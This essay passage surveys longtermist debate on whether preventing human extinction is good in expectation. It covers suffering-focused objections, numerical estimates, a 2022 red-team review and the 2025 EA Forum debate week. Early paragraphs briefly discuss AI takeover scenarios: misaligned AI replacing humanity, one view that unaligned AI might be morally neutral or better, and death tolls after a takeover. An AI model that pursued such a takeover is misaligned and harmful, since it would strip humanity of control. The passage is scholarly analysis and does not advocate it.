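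Some writers question the preference for human successors even on views that give happiness full weight. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that alignment work could easily be neutral on total utilitarian grounds unless it makes future beings more likely to be conscious, a claim it says people should prove rather than assume. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers a person or small group using AI to seize power. It suggests that future AI systems may meet human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. Its reason is that current models are already more patient, honest and selfless, though it adds that more training for economic output could make them less nice. But a future ruled by one randomly chosen person is a low standard of comparison, and probably not what Brauner and Grosse-Holz had in mind when they wrote of human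 values.

Riché thinks that letting a misaligned AI loose would be strongly negative, and much worse than leaving space to aliens. Another civilisation might still give its AI good values, which a misaligned AI already lacks. Riché also says that a misaligned AI that survives its takeover should count as "no extinction", since intelligence from Earth continues. On this definition, much alignment work improves the future without reducing extinction risk. This may separate the cases more clearly than treating AI as an exception.

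### Suffering that already exists

Colonisation could reduce suffering if the universe already contains a lot of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that we might come to care about fundamental physics, if even particles have some form of experience. We might also discover that we live in a simulation and can affect what lies outside it, or find ways to cooperate with agents in distant parts of the universe. They admit that these ideas look weird, and they put most of the weight on possibilities nobody has thought of yet. They expect some to exist because people have repeatedly discovered that they care about more than they thought, most recently wild animals and far-future beings.

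In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate how much suffering our descendants might relieve, using inputs they call "wild guesses". They assume a 20 per cent chance that we would find the universe already full of things we care about. In that case, future agents would spend 25 per cent of their altruistic resources on relieving existing suffering and the rest on creating new value. They also assume that these agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the exact opposite, such as deliberate cruelty, and that a unit of resources would relieve as much suffering as it could create.

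Brauner and Grosse-Holz take 40 to 1 to mean that one-fortieth, or 2.5 per cent, of everything future agents spend on altruism and its opposite goes towards creating suffering. Relieving suffering takes 20 per cent × 25 per cent × 97.5 per cent, or about 5 per cent. Survival would then relieve about twice as much suffering as it created, which would make it good even for someone who gives no weight to happiness. They call this an upper bound, since the universe may not contain enough suffering to use up the resources set aside for relieving it.

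DiGiovanni accepts every input except the ratio of 40 to 1. He expects lasting civilisations to favour spreading life and thinks some of their well-meant efforts would add to suffering, so he would allow 10 to 1 at most. At that ratio, relief falls slightly to 4.5 per cent, while the suffering created rises to 10 per cent. The two are equal at 21 to 1, so halving the paper's ratio would make the suffering created exceed the relief.

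Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example of altruism that could go wrong. Tomasik thinks that even if future generations came to care about sentience in physics, they would be more likely to make physics more vivid, while he would want the opposite. As in part 1, Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that their argument matters less to people with such unusual preferences.

A larger problem is that the estimate weighs the relief of existing suffering only against suffering that agents create deliberately. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that whatever agents do for themselves has no average effect on beings already out there, and they leave out the new beings that indifferent agents might create as tools. Yet they say in part 1 that some of the most discussed risks of astronomical suffering are side effects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* calls suffering that is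 an unintended consequence of pursuing large goals "incidental", and separates it from intentional harm and from suffering that involves no agent.

Even a small amount of incidental suffering could reverse the result. Suppose nine-tenths of all future resources went to aims we are neutral about, so that these aims received nine times R. The margin in favour of survival is about 2.5 per cent of what R could achieve, so it would disappear if each unit spent on neutral aims incidentally caused roughly a quarter of one per cent of the suffering that a unit spent on deliberate cruelty would cause. Side effects could also reduce suffering. DiGiovanni notes that a civilisation harvesting planets for resources might reduce the number of wild animals on them, much as cities have done on Earth, and that relieving alien suffering might take so few resources that even slight concern would be enough to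 motivate it.

A calculation like this can show that a suffering-focused person should consider the suffering that survivors might relieve before dismissing survival, and it identifies the guesses that matter most. It can't show that relief would outweigh harm, because that depends on whether the true ratio is closer to 40 to 1 or 10 to 1, and nobody has evidence favouring one over the other.

### Side effects of real efforts

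The arguments so far would be enough if efforts to reduce extinction risk had no other effects. They do have others, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think are mostly good. A pandemic or nuclear war is far more likely to cause a global catastrophe, killing hundreds of millions of people and collapsing society, than to kill everyone. Work against extinction from such causes therefore also prevents many disasters from which humanity would recover.

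Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry, like Tomasik in 2013, that survivors might race to build advanced AI and, like Gloor, that the survivors' values might be worse. Drawing on Nick Beckstead, they argue that recent social progress is historically unusual and that we hardly understand what drives it, so we can't be confident that it would start again. They also cite an opposing view from Christiano, who thinks a civilisation that successfully rebuilt would regain most of its potential for good.

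A rough estimate, based on how likely catastrophes are and how much damage each would do, puts the long-term benefit of preventing them at about 50 per cent of the benefit of preventing extinction. This would be the result if catastrophes were ten times as likely as extinction and each did a twentieth as much damage. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that, on some plausible assumptions, a single catastrophe could reduce expected value about as much as extinction would, for instance if repeated collapses kept survivors from ever reaching the future we want. If catastrophes were also ten times as likely as extinction, they would then matter ten times as much.

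Neither estimate is much use to a pessimist, because both measure the loss of a future that the pessimist does not want. A more useful calculation starts from Gloor's estimate of an 80 to 93 per cent chance that a pandemic or nuclear war would only delay space colonisation. Suppose colonisation without such a disaster is worth −20, and the chance of mere delay is 90 per cent. The expected value after a disaster is then −18 if the survivors' descendants colonise space just as badly as we would have, and −20 if they do so about 11 per cent worse. If they do any worse than that, even the pessimist should want to prevent the disaster. Across Gloor's range, this threshold lies between about 8 and 25 per cent.

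Those thresholds are low enough to make this the most promising argument for a suffering-focused reader, though it is hard to say whether a rebuilt civilisation would be that much worse. Gloor tentatively judged the benefits too small. DiGiovanni notes that catastrophes would slightly lower the chance of developing the technology needed for space colonisation, but he still thinks it could be promising to prevent the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation.

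Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude AI from this argument because they think a misaligned AI is more likely to cause complete extinction than a catastrophe with survivors who recover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal extinction after an AI takeover at only about 25 per cent, and expected deaths at around half of all people. Excluding AI still makes sense if that is right, because survivors living under an all-powerful AI would have little chance to rebuild their own civilisation.

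Preventing extinction also tends to require coordination, because a single group could release a deadly virus or start a nuclear war. Some efforts promote peace and cooperation directly, while others do so within one field, such as agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Others make people feel safer, as disease surveillance may do by reducing the threat of bioterrorism. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people in a more stable world to make wiser decisions and develop AI more carefully, which would reduce the risk of some of the worst futures.

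DiGiovanni agrees that this makes work against extinction look better, but replies that anyone who mainly wants more coordination should promote it directly. Similarly, the people who are best at preventing extinction are probably not the best at preventing recoverable catastrophes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly concede this. They say that narrowly targeted projects are more neglected and so look more promising for reducing extinction risk, but probably do less for global cooperation than broad ones. A suffering-focused donor who accepts part 3 therefore has a better reason to fund diplomacy than bunkers or vaccine research.

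One of the five people who wrote *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* gives a 30 per cent chance that a button that reduced extinction risk and changed nothing else would have positive expected value, but a 75 per cent chance that real efforts, taken together, do. Most of that confidence comes from AI alignment, which the author thinks also reduces s-risks. The 75 per cent estimate therefore gives little support to work on pandemics or nuclear war, which the article's argument about catastrophes is meant to justify.

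### How the authors rank these arguments

In the comments, Brauner ranked existing suffering as the most relevant of the arguments he found strong, followed by global catastrophes and then the danger that another civilisation would be worse than ours. The article gives a different order for the most sceptical reader imaginable, someone with a strongly disvalue-focused, unusual and very stable moral view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put catastrophes and coordination first, existing suffering second, other civilisations third and option value last.

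The two lists are compatible, because someone with stable and unusual values expects few moral discoveries and can't rely on future agents to respond well to them. But the difference matters for suffering-focused readers with such values. The argument Brauner found most relevant is weaker for them, and its only numerical support is an estimate that changes sign when one guess is halved. The argument about catastrophes depends less on what distant descendants will want, but it supports preventing collapse and conflict more directly than preventing extinction.

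## Ethical objections and later judgements

DiGiovanni's 2021 critique disputes both the forecasts and the method of adding up happiness and suffering. On the total view, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, however intense. If that is wrong, a future could contain far more happiness than suffering and still not be worth bringing about.

### Suffering that happiness cannot outweigh

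DiGiovanni's main argument uses a problem for the total view that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that one world holds a billion people with a welfare of +100 each and no suffering, for a total of +100 billion. A second world holds ten billion people whose lives are pure agony, at −100 each, which comes to −1 trillion. If the second world also holds more than 11 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.1 each, they contribute over 1.1 trillion. The second world's total then exceeds +100 billion, so the total view ranks it above the first.

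Giving suffering extra weight only raises the number of barely good lives needed for the second world to count as better. If each unit of suffering counts ten times, the second world needs more than 101 trillion such lives. DiGiovanni doubts that the conclusion is easier to accept if the small goods are knowledge, beauty or justice instead of happiness.

DiGiovanni proposes a rule that blocks it, the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world of arbitrarily good lives with no bad experiences is no worse than any world where some beings experience only terrible suffering, whoever else lives there. To respect the principle, he defends views on which no amount of happiness makes up for suffering beyond a certain intensity.

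The threshold matters because without it a single pinprick could make an otherwise perfect world bad. But it also implies that one person's pain just above the threshold is worse than any number of people's pain just below it, even if the sufferers could hardly tell the two apart. DiGiovanni replies that this objection has the same form as an argument for fanaticism, the view that a minute chance of a vast enough reward is better than a near-certain ordinary good. That argument also uses a series of small trades that each look sensible to reach a conclusion many people reject. The parallel is fair, but it shows only that such reasoning can mislead, not that it does so here or where the threshold should be.

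On a view like this, the value of survival depends on whether it raises or lowers the expected amount of unbearable suffering. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that astronomically many future lives will be mostly misery, even if happier lives greatly outnumber them. He doesn't conclude from this alone that extinction would be better, since human colonisation could be less bad than the alternatives. That depends on the estimates about other civilisations and existing suffering, which he finds too weak to support the article's conclusion.

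A common reply to suffering-focused views is that nobody can properly imagine billions of happy lives, so our intuitions undervalue them. DiGiovanni responds that other biases work in the opposite direction. When people accept pain for the sake of something good, the good thing often also prevents or relieves suffering, so their choice may not show that pleasure alone outweighs pain. People may also favour whatever already exists. He suggests that if there were no humans, it is unclear that we would blame a supernatural being for declining to create them, given the suffering they would experience and inflict. Such explanations are easy to find for almost any moral intuition, and I do not expect them to persuade someone who starts from the opposite one.

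Suffering-focused views have hard consequences too. One of Arrhenius's theorems shows that five principles, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true. Symmetric views, which weigh happiness and suffering equally, violate a principle that roughly rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Strongly suffering-focused views violate another, which roughly forbids giving up any number of excellent lives to spare one person a life slightly worse than nothing. DiGiovanni concludes that neither side has a clear advantage. He grants that Brauner and Grosse-Holz are probably right for utilitarians who value a single good, such as happiness, and don't give suffering much more weight.

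### What moral uncertainty recommends

DiGiovanni thinks people who are unsure which view is right should become less confident that preventing extinction is good, especially because most longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) don't take suffering-focused views seriously enough. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a March 2025 debate drew the opposite lesson, arguing that most moral views, though not all, recommend preventing extinction, and that no other proposal for shaping the future has such wide support.

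Both inferences depend on how one combines the views. Suppose someone gives 80 per cent credence to a balanced view on which survival is worth +10, and 20 per cent to a suffering-focused view on which it is worth −30. The weighted average is 8 − 6 = +2. If the second figure is −50 instead, the average is −2. The two views have no common unit, so there is no way to settle which figure is right. On a view that no amount of good can compensate for some suffering, no finite figure is low enough, and even 1 per cent credence in that view could decide the matter. Counting how many views favour survival avoids this problem, but it ignores how much is at stake under each view.

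Like Gloor, DiGiovanni rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, partly because of moral uncertainty and the value of cooperation. He adds that such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and might cause catastrophes that leave survivors. He wants people who doubt the article's conclusion to reduce suffering in other ways.

### The red team's verdict

In 2022, five people replied to the article as a red team in a challenge organised by Training for Good. A red team's job is to attack a claim, whatever its members think of it. The five had little background in the subject, and many had first looked at the questions within the previous month. They committed themselves to the critical side before doing much research, but they tried to avoid arguments they believed to be wrong or misleading.

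One member, Aaron Bergman, reached a position close to DiGiovanni's by thinking about a single person. He would refuse a week of the worst possible torture for any amount of happiness, and he believes that a perfectly rational and selfish person who cared only about pleasure and pain would refuse too. He says we should trust this intuition unless there is a compelling argument that enough happiness can offset any harm.

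The best such argument Bergman knows comes from Holden Karnofsky, who reasons that people rightly accept tiny risks of terrible outcomes for modest benefits. If 100 million people each accept a one-in-100-million risk of death for a small benefit, one of them will die on average, but the combined benefits seem to justify it. Bergman objects that death removes something good, whereas torture creates something bad and can be far worse. He adds that people reason poorly about tiny probabilities, so their willingness to walk to the shops despite a slight risk of being kidnapped and tortured is weak evidence about what is rational.

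He also questions whether every amount of suffering corresponds to a finite number. As an invented example, suppose the happiness needed to offset suffering of intensity s is s/(10 − s). The happiness needed is 1 at intensity 5, 9 at intensity 9, and 99 at intensity 9.9. At intensity 10, no amount is enough. It is mathematically consistent for happiness to offset suffering over most of the scale but not at this limit.

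This shows that Bergman's view is coherent. His case for believing it is weaker, because it starts from an intuition that not everyone shares. He assumes that anyone who would accept the torture must be relying on an argument that happiness can offset any harm, but some people may find the trade worthwhile without such an argument. They could then demand a compelling argument from him.

The members ended their report with their credences that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value.

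| Member | Credence |
|---|---|
| ES | 85% |
| Aaron Bergman | 30% for lowering the risk and changing nothing else; 75% for real efforts taken together |
| Jac | 55%, assuming classical utilitarianism |
| Hasan | 50% |
| Unnamed member | 95% for extinction from AI; 75% for other causes |

None of the five gave real efforts less than even odds, although their task was to find fault. This is mild evidence that the objections are not decisive, but only mild, because there were few respondents, all newcomers, and they answered slightly different questions.

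The gap between Bergman's figures of 30 and 75 per cent comes mostly from AI alignment, and it is more informative than the figures themselves. He came to think that the value of survival as such and the value of actual work against extinction are almost unrelated questions. Large asteroids and exploding stars are exceptions, because preventing them does little besides preventing extinction.

He multiplied a 70 per cent chance that pure extinction prevention is bad by a 75 per cent chance that real efforts are good, and got a 52.5 per cent chance that both are true. He acknowledges that this treats the two judgements as independent. If real efforts are good whenever pure prevention is good, the figure falls to 45 per cent. Either way, someone with his credences has reason to fund work on AI while doubting whether anyone should try to prevent supervolcanic eruptions.

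### Survival or a better future

Even people who think survival is good in expectation may have something better to work on. One candidate is moral circle expansion, getting people to care about more kinds of beings, such as farmed animals and digital minds. In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued for prioritising it over reducing extinction risk through AI alignment. He thought technology might make factory farming obsolete but would not remove other motives for harming powerless minds, such as cheap labour and blackmail.

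In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) scored arguments on both sides by how strongly they suggest the future will be good or bad. He then combined his own estimates and other people's in various ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the total varied with the method, not how likely the future is to be bad. The scores are subjective and many of the arguments overlap. Anthis himself recommends treating all such estimates with great caution.

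Anthis complains that Brauner and Grosse-Holz missed many of the arguments, and that they and similar writers concentrate on human intentions, the persistence of animal suffering, and population ethics. This fairly describes much of part 1 but leaves out most of parts 2 and 3. Two items on his own list, what would happen to the universe without us and how a near-extinction would change the survivors, are among the article's main subjects.

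His case for different priorities doesn't require the future to be bad. He separates population risks, which threaten the number of future individuals, from quality risks, which threaten how well their lives go. If the average future life has a value of about zero, adding more lives achieves almost nothing, while improving them could achieve a great deal. He therefore thinks preventing extinction must have a highly positive value to deserve priority over the alternatives. He also thinks far fewer longtermists work explicitly on quality risks than on population risks, though he notes that most political movements try to improve society in some way.

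Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubted that improvements in today's values would last. Anthis replies that a change can have lasting effects without lasting itself. A peace deal between great powers might collapse within a decade but still improve the long-term outlook, for example by inspiring other deals. It would be futile only if it provoked an equal reaction against peace. This answers the claim that a change must be permanent to matter in the long term, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict whether the later effects will be good or bad.

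The philosopher William MacAskill, at Forethought, has pursued a similar priority in *Better Futures*, a series of essays whose subjects include moral error, the character of AI systems and the governance of space. An invented example shows the appeal of this priority. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve half of the value it could. Removing all extinction risk would add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times as much. However, improving surviving futures may also be much harder than reducing extinction risk.

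A suffering-focused reader who values survival at −20 has no reason to make it more likely, but can value improving the futures in which humanity survives as much as an optimist does. Work to improve those futures is useful whether they are good or bad overall, provided that the people doing it know what would make them better.

### The 2025 debate week

The Effective Altruism Forum asked its users about this choice during its *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), which ran from 17 to 23 March. Users voted on the statement that, on the margin (meaning the best use of the next available person or donation), "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Nearly two-thirds of the about 85 people whose votes appeared beside their comments disagreed. This count includes only voters who chose to comment, and many of them were close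 to the middle.

Participants could disagree with the statement without doubting the value of survival. The organisers defined "our" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so, as on Riché's definition, an AI takeover might not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed strongly, considers the risk from AI the most important problem but classed nearly all work on it as improving futures in which "we" survive. Another participant found the definition so far from ordinary usage that they ignored it and agreed with the statement. Two people who wanted to fund the same AI safety project could therefore vote on opposite sides.

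Many who agreed with the statement were judging what is achievable. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* thought that improving good futures probably matters more but is much harder to do. Another thought that survival has positive value, though not robustly, and that improving the future is more robustly valuable if anyone can achieve it. The two agree about a good deal, but the first voted for the statement and the second voted against it.

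In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) invited questions for the week's written discussion, giving as an example whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Broad support helps in practice because it lets people who disagree about ethics work together. The forum user jackva thought the whole exercise had little use, because few projects fall predictably on one side of the line between preventing extinction and improving the future, and feared that discussing such trade-offs in public would put off potential allies.

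Votes like these show that a community which gives extinction risk unusual attention disagrees about how much priority it deserves. They are poor evidence about whether survival is good, because the voters' opinions are far from independent. The voters chose to take part, read many of the same writers and could see one another's reasons. Anthis wanted a more careful survey of perhaps 5 to 30 people who had read the main arguments and would give ranges instead of single numbers, but that too would mostly measure informed intuition.

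### Whether anyone can know

One participant in the debate wrote only that they had no idea. DiGiovanni called this "the most honest answer" from an impartial altruistic perspective. He develops the idea in more recent work on what he calls unawareness, arguing that when we estimate the value of an action over billions of years, we leave out possibilities nobody has conceived of, and we have no good way to tell how they would change the total.

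Brauner and Grosse-Holz count unknown possibilities in favour of survival, because later generations may discover suffering that they could relieve. The red team counts them against survival, because they could include astronomical suffering from causes that nobody has imagined. Both guesses are reasonable. Suppose the evidence can only place the expected value of survival between −20 and +30. Taking the midpoint would make survival worth +5, but moving the lower limit to −40 would make it −5, and the choice between those limits would be arbitrary. On this view, saying that the sign is unknown is more accurate than reporting a small positive number.

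Many people reply that we have to act anyway, and that a rough best guess is better than none. The same doubt also applies to other attempts to improve the distant future. In 2021 DiGiovanni recommended reducing s-risks and improving the future's course as more promising alternatives, but those projects also have unforeseeable effects over billions of years. Partly because of recent work by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, one suffering-focused participant in the 2025 debate said they were very unsure whether anyone is well placed to improve the distant future. A person who fully accepts the argument loses the long-term case both for and against preventing extinction, but still has a reason to protect the billions of people whom an extinction event would kill.
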